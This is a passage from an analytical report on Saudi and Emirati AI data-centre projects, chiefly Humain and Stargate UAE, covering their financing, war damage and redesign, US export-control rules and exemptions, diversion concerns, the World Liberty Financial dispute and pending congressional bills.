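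Even so, the money Humain had secured by November 2026 came largely from the Saudi state. Aramco, the state oil company, took 49% of Humain and left PIF with 51%, in a deal that brought 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment. On 9 November Arab News reported that the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, had agreed to lend $667 million for computing equipment and power connections. These were the first loans under a January framework for possible funding of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of capacity.

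These sums are small for data centres full of AI chips. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion for 1 GW, or $30 million a megawatt (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). At that price, 250 MW would cost $7.5 billion, and the January framework would cover about a sixth of it. Humain's lower target for 2030, 1.9 GW, would cost $57 billion, while the Aramco transaction, the full loan framework and the proposed fund total about $6.3 billion. Humain can borrow against that, and customers such as Amazon may buy their own chips, but the gap explains why Humain is looking abroad for capital.

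### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE's plan was larger than Saudi Arabia's and concentrated on one site. Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a site of ten square miles (26 square kilometres) with 5 GW of data centres and a science park. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would supply the electricity. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

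G42 builds the campus and runs it with American companies. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The two governments reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and for other cloud providers they approve. Emirati companies and ministries can still use it as customers of those providers.

The UAE's location suits this kind of business. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, according to the Commerce Department, and shorter distances reduce the delay between a question and an answer. That delay matters when people use a finished model, but hardly at all during training, which can be done anywhere with enough power. Demand from those users is still a forecast. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* points out that G42's announcement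 names no overseas customers.

Only the first gigawatt had a known main user. In October 2025 G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was "in deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the other four gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. A draft of the US–UAE AI framework reportedly allowed imports of 500,000 chips a year, enough to fill about one gigawatt at Heim's rate.

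### Stargate UAE

The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the programme of American data centres run by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Mohamed bin Zayed's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a release on the president's website. Nvidia will supply GB300 systems, and Cisco will provide the network and security. The release also lists SoftBank as a partner but does not specify its role. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as half of an exchange in which the UAE also invests in Stargate sites in the United States.

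The partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, divided the gigawatt into five phases and expected to finish them all in about three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, narrowed the date for the first phase to the third quarter of 2026. By then more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete, The National (2025) reported. The newspaper gave the campus's area as 19.2 square kilometres, about a quarter less than the original ten square miles.

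Satellite images support the account of fast early progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of data centres, dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025. By 16 November, two 100 MW buildings were partly complete, but there was no clear sign of work on the other eight needed for the full gigawatt.

### Whether the first 200 MW is running

Al Mubarak's deadline passed on 30 September 2026, apparently without an announcement that the first phase had opened. On 26 October EconoTimes reported that G42 still expected the phase to start in 2026 but had given no date. Epoch AI's entry, last updated on 23 November, lists the site as under construction with no computing power in operation.

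Epoch AI also forecasts that both buildings will be operational on 1 December 2026. Its latest detailed image of the site is a year old. It estimated the date by comparing the buildings with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind that one but were rising faster. The listing of zero megawatts in November is weak evidence by itself, because it follows from the forecast date and not from a recent look at the site.

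The first phase was probably close to completion but not yet in public service at the beginning of December. G42 could still deliver it in 2026, as it originally promised. Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole gigawatt is January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion, but the estimate relies on images from before the war with Iran.

### The Iran war

Early in the war, Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. In March 2026 the strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. The damage showed companies drawn to the Gulf by cheap power and political stability that data centres there could become military targets.

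In April Iran's armed forces directly threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of its supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". G42 had not made the location public, but two sources told Reuters that the site is indeed near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

Construction in Abu Dhabi continued during the war. G42 and the other state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to people cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain said its plans remained on schedule.

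On 11 September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that UAE officials were revising the plan for the campus. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would continue on its present site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering underground buildings for later phases, and sites inside the mountains of the north and north-east for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also included interceptors against drones and missiles, jamming equipment, stronger concrete, and extra power and cooling systems.

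Splitting the campus would limit the damage from any one attack, but it would leave more sites to defend and more power connections to build. Training one very large model on all the chips would also be harder, because the chips exchange data constantly during training and need fast links. The split would have less effect on answering requests from users across the region, which the Commerce Department emphasised in May 2025, because separate sites can handle separate requests.

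G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. It said the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" against the security standards for critical infrastructure, but did not say whether it would split the site. OpenAI reported "good progress". These replies are consistent with the Reuters account, in which the first phase stays where it is and the changes mainly affect the other four gigawatts. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

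## Export permissions, safeguards and the security dispute

By December 2026 the UAE had much easier access to American AI chips than Saudi Arabia. The Emirati government and eight American companies could receive advanced chips in the UAE without an export licence, as could G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until April 2027. Other buyers in the UAE and all buyers in Saudi Arabia still needed a licence. Critics in Congress feared the chips would end up serving China, and some Democrats also questioned the Emirati money that had gone into a Trump family business.

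### The agreement with the UAE

The US and UAE governments described their AI framework in press releases in May 2025. Its best-known term, a yearly quota of chips, came from a Reuters report about a draft and was not in the press releases.

| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| The UAE invests in, builds or finances US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own | Published by the White House |
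| The UAE brings its national security rules closer to American ones and protects US technology from diversion | Published by the White House |
| The two countries tighten checks on customers, and the campus serves American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Published by the U.S. Department of Commerce |
| The UAE may import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 | Reported from a draft |
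| G42 receives 20% of those chips and American companies the rest | Reported from a draft |

The reported quota would give G42 100,000 chips a year and American companies 400,000. The full quota would fill about a gigawatt of capacity a year, so the 5 GW campus would take about five years to fill.

The customer checks matter because a data centre can serve people anywhere. Under "know your customer" rules, a provider must verify who a customer is, and often who owns it, before renting out its chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. But the Department of Commerce did not explain who would do the checks, which customers would fail them or what would happen if the UAE broke the rules.

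### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Trump and the crown prince signed a Strategic Economic Partnership in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. It covered fields such as energy, mining and defence, and gave political backing to the company deals announced that day, but it did not exempt Saudi buyers from US export controls.

The United States and Saudi Arabia reached a separate AI agreement when the crown prince visited Washington in November. The White House said the memorandum of understanding would give the kingdom access to "world-leading American systems" while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Its summary includes no chip quota and, unlike the Emirati one, no promise to match Saudi data centres with American ones. As a practical result of the agreement, the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain a day later.

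### The licences of 2025

The first permits for the UAE took almost five months. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had licensed Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars for American companies' projects there, but none for G42. Microsoft said in November that it had received licences in September for chips with the computing power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model. It planned to use the more powerful GB300s, so the actual number of chips was much smaller. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration.

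G42 and Humain each got approval on 19 November 2025 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the two companies. The department did not publish them.

The approval covered the 18,000 chips Humain had ordered in May and almost as many again. It was a modest start for G42, whose 35,000 chips are 7% of the reported yearly quota and need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE. The other chips for that phase would have to come under American companies' licences or later approvals. G42 (2025) nevertheless presented this approval as the step from planning to deployment.

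BIS cleared two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain, to own leading chips instead of only renting them from an American company. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the decision as a regulatory precedent for dealing with other countries on AI.

### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS went much further for the UAE the following summer, moving it from group D:4, whose members need licences for advanced chips, to A:5, which contains many of America's closest partners. BIS cited the UAE's export controls, its trade with the United States and its help in the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury to the US military). TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon had approached the White House after the war began.

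The change of group did not free the whole country from licensing. Some press reports suggested that it did, as National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) noted. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE and then exempted recipients on a list:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
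| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company | Licence required; BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| State-owned companies, government contractors and all other companies | Licence required unless BIS adds them to the list |

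The rule does not limit the number of chips a listed recipient can receive, though the reported quota may still apply under the agreement between the governments.

The government agencies and the American companies also gained easier access to other sensitive goods through a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. The goods include certain military goods and satellites, as well as thermal cameras that a data centre might use for security. G42 and Core42 received the exemption for chips only.

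### Two shipments under the rule

A server maker that wanted to send 1,000 GB300s to G42 in Abu Dhabi, for example, would first have to identify every end user and the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the goods. The shipment needs a licence unless all of them are on the list. OpenAI is on it, so its part in Stargate UAE does not trigger the licence requirement. The exemption for American companies extends to all their subsidiaries, but the G42 entry names only the parent and one other unit, which is not Khazna, G42's data-centre company.

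The seller must also check for prohibited uses and users, because being on the list does not lift separate rules, such as those against supporting certain weapons programmes. A seller that knows G42 will pass the chips to an unapproved company cannot rely on G42's exemption.

If the buyer is a private Emirati hospital group that is not on the list, the seller can apply for a licence for the shipment, as before July, or the hospital group can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must decide on that request within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes the same process for the wider licence exception. Approval does not take effect immediately, because BIS must then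 start the process of amending the list.

Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* says little detail is available on this process. BIS said it would weigh an applicant's compliance record and American security interests, but gave no minimum standard. The hospital group may find it easier to rent computing power from Microsoft or another approved provider, as most Emirati customers were expected to do under the May 2025 framework.

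Saudi Arabia remains in D:4 and has no such list. An American company therefore needs a licence to send GB300s to its own data centre in Riyadh, but could send the same chips to Abu Dhabi without one. The Saudi AI memorandum may make approval more likely, but it does not replace the licence. BIS has not explained why it treated the two countries differently, but its reasons for favouring the UAE, especially the war and the UAE's export-control system, suggest that it does not regard the July rule as a standard offer to Gulf partners.

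### The April 2027 condition

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts before then. In its Federal Register explanation of the rule, BIS said the two must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply for approval like any other firm. It did not define a US company. In *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, Morrison Foerster interprets the phrase to mean a company headquartered in the United States.

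G42 could move its legal headquarters to Delaware while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control, but selling a majority stake to American investors would change who makes the decisions, at least formally. In September 2026 TNW relayed a Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about a majority sale, and that a new American entity was another option. G42 declined to comment on the talks. It already had American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but they did not control it.

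If the exemption lapses, sellers will need licences for new shipments to the two companies. BIS could grant them quickly, and the lapse would not by itself require G42 to return chips it already had. The uncertainty still makes financing harder for a company planning several gigawatts of data centres, because lenders want to know that the buildings will have chips. It also gives Washington continuing influence over G42, which may be the purpose of the deadline.

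### Diversion and G42's Chinese ties

As soon as the Gulf deals became public, members of Congress raised concerns that the chips could be diverted to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, warned in May 2025 that Beijing could exploit new chip deals made without a new export rule, and asked for safeguards first. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said the administration had not made clear how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips from China.

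Their concern was partly about G42, which had used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) refers to an alleged history of technology transfers to China. G42 called such an allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

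G42 had removed the Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42's ties to China had been cut. After the July rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, described some of the commentary on it as "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

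David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defended the deals in May 2025, writing that China would have liked to make them itself and that Trump had got there first. In this view, the Gulf would buy from Huawei if Washington refused to sell. The following month he argued that smuggling was easy to detect because the chips sit in two-ton racks about eight feet tall, which an inspector could count by visiting a data centre.

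Sacks was right that a GB300 rack is harder to hide than a box of loose chips, but inspectors still have to count the racks. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and the Capitol Forum reported in July 2026 that the agency's chief considered its enforcement staff too small. House Democrats were also seeking records on a suspected diversion case in Singapore and asking whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). That case did not concern the Gulf, but it tests the same inspectors' ability to detect diversion.

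The administration also somewhat reduced the incentive to divert chips by letting China buy weaker ones openly. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The much more powerful GB300 remains barred to China, so there is still an incentive to smuggle it.

### Chinese customers of Gulf data centres

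A Chinese company can rent chips in a Gulf data centre instead of smuggling them. It can send its data there, train a model and download the result. Inspectors who count racks will not detect this, because the chips stay where they should be.

The first safeguards were the May 2025 customer checks. By early 2026 G42 had added technical controls, which it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Helberg told the February hearing that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its computing clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented". The plan may have been less settled than he implied. Two months later the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

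Tolomia (2026) reports that in May 2026 BIS reaffirmed the general licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. The requirement applies when a Chinese subsidiary buys chips in Dubai, but not when it rents them.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a BIS rule of 19 November 2026, covers the renting of computing power. It requires a licence to send chips to a data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or far fewer GB300s. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several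 sites. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

A place on the UAE list does not override the part of the regulations that contains the new restriction. G42 can therefore receive chips without a licence to serve its approved customers, but not to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese AI company. The rule depends on what the seller and the operator know. A Chinese buyer could hide behind a shell company or rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, so customer checks remain essential.

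### Computing power moving abroad

Another objection is that cheap energy and state money could draw so many advanced chips to the Gulf that the United States would lose some of its lead in AI computing power, even if none of the chips reached China. As long as these chips are scarce, any sent to Abu Dhabi are unavailable to American data centres.

The administration's reply was the matching requirement. The UAE's ambassador counted American data centres among his country's long-term investments in his *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025). Matching the full campus would require 5 GW of data centres in the United States. At the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for Stargate UAE, that would cost $150 billion, about a tenth of the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge.

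The UAE's matching investment may not add to American computing power. The UAE can "invest in, build, or finance" the data centres, so it could put money into a project that would have gone ahead anyway. Even if the data centres were all new, the American share of the world's AI computing power would fall and the UAE's would rise, because the United States already has most of it and each country would add the same amount. The better defence of the policy is that American companies would own or use most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, 80% of them under the reported quota.

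### Leverage and misuse by Gulf rulers

Gulf governments could still have power over chips that American companies own. Once OpenAI or Microsoft serves millions of customers from Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could threaten the companies' electricity, permits or staff during a dispute with Washington. The Gulf monarchies could also use the computing power to monitor dissidents, or for military purposes that the United States opposes.

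Washington also has leverage, because Gulf data centres depend on American software, spare parts and new generations of chips. G42's record suggests that this leverage works, since the company gave up Huawei, accepted monitoring and is now considering American ownership. According to TNW, each concession earned it a temporary permission. But that leverage could weaken once the Gulf has installed several gigawatts of capacity, because refusing new chips would then limit growth without shutting down existing data centres.

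The safeguards against misuse within the UAE are weaker. The published terms focus on diversion and foreign access, with no mention of surveillance. The July 2026 rule loosened controls further by letting the Emirati armed forces and other state bodies obtain chips without a licence. Their access has no expiry date, whereas G42's does. General restrictions on prohibited military and weapons uses still apply, but BIS no longer has to approve each shipment, which was its main opportunity to ask what an agency wanted the chips for.

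### The World Liberty Financial dispute

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family co-founded in 2024. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of it for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42, so he had an interest in both the Trump family's business and Trump's decisions on chips.

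He also chairs MGX, which invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a World Liberty stablecoin (a digital token intended to keep the value of one dollar). The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars it receives from selling the tokens and keep the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty $80 million a year for as long as the tokens remained in use. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the July 2026 rule after BIS promised MGX favourable treatment, and called on Lutnick to testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

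The White House answered that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that he had no conflict of interest. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. At the February hearing, Helberg said the accusation assumed that the UAE had obtained something it could not otherwise have had, when the United States wanted to export its chips anyway.

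None of this is evidence that Trump traded chips for money, and no official inquiry has found that he did. The first licences in 2025 also excluded G42, which weighs against the idea that they were a reward for its chairman. But the replies do not remove the conflict of interest. Trump can still profit even though the trust keeps him out of management, and Helberg's argument covers the general policy without addressing the decisions to favour G42 and MGX by name.

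### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress wanted to put chip controls into law, where an administration could not relax them by itself. Four proposals have drawn the most attention:

- The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a means of checking where exported chips are. It would affect the Gulf most directly.
- The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over buyers in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December 2025.
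- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to renting chips over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026.
- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can object to arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the same month.

The November 2026 rule on remote access shares part of the House bill's aim, but it controls shipments of the chips rather than their rental. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The administration could amend or withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

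Any of these bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses and their committees, so they will be able to subpoena records on the Gulf licences and on World Liberty. Trump could still veto any new bill, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each house.
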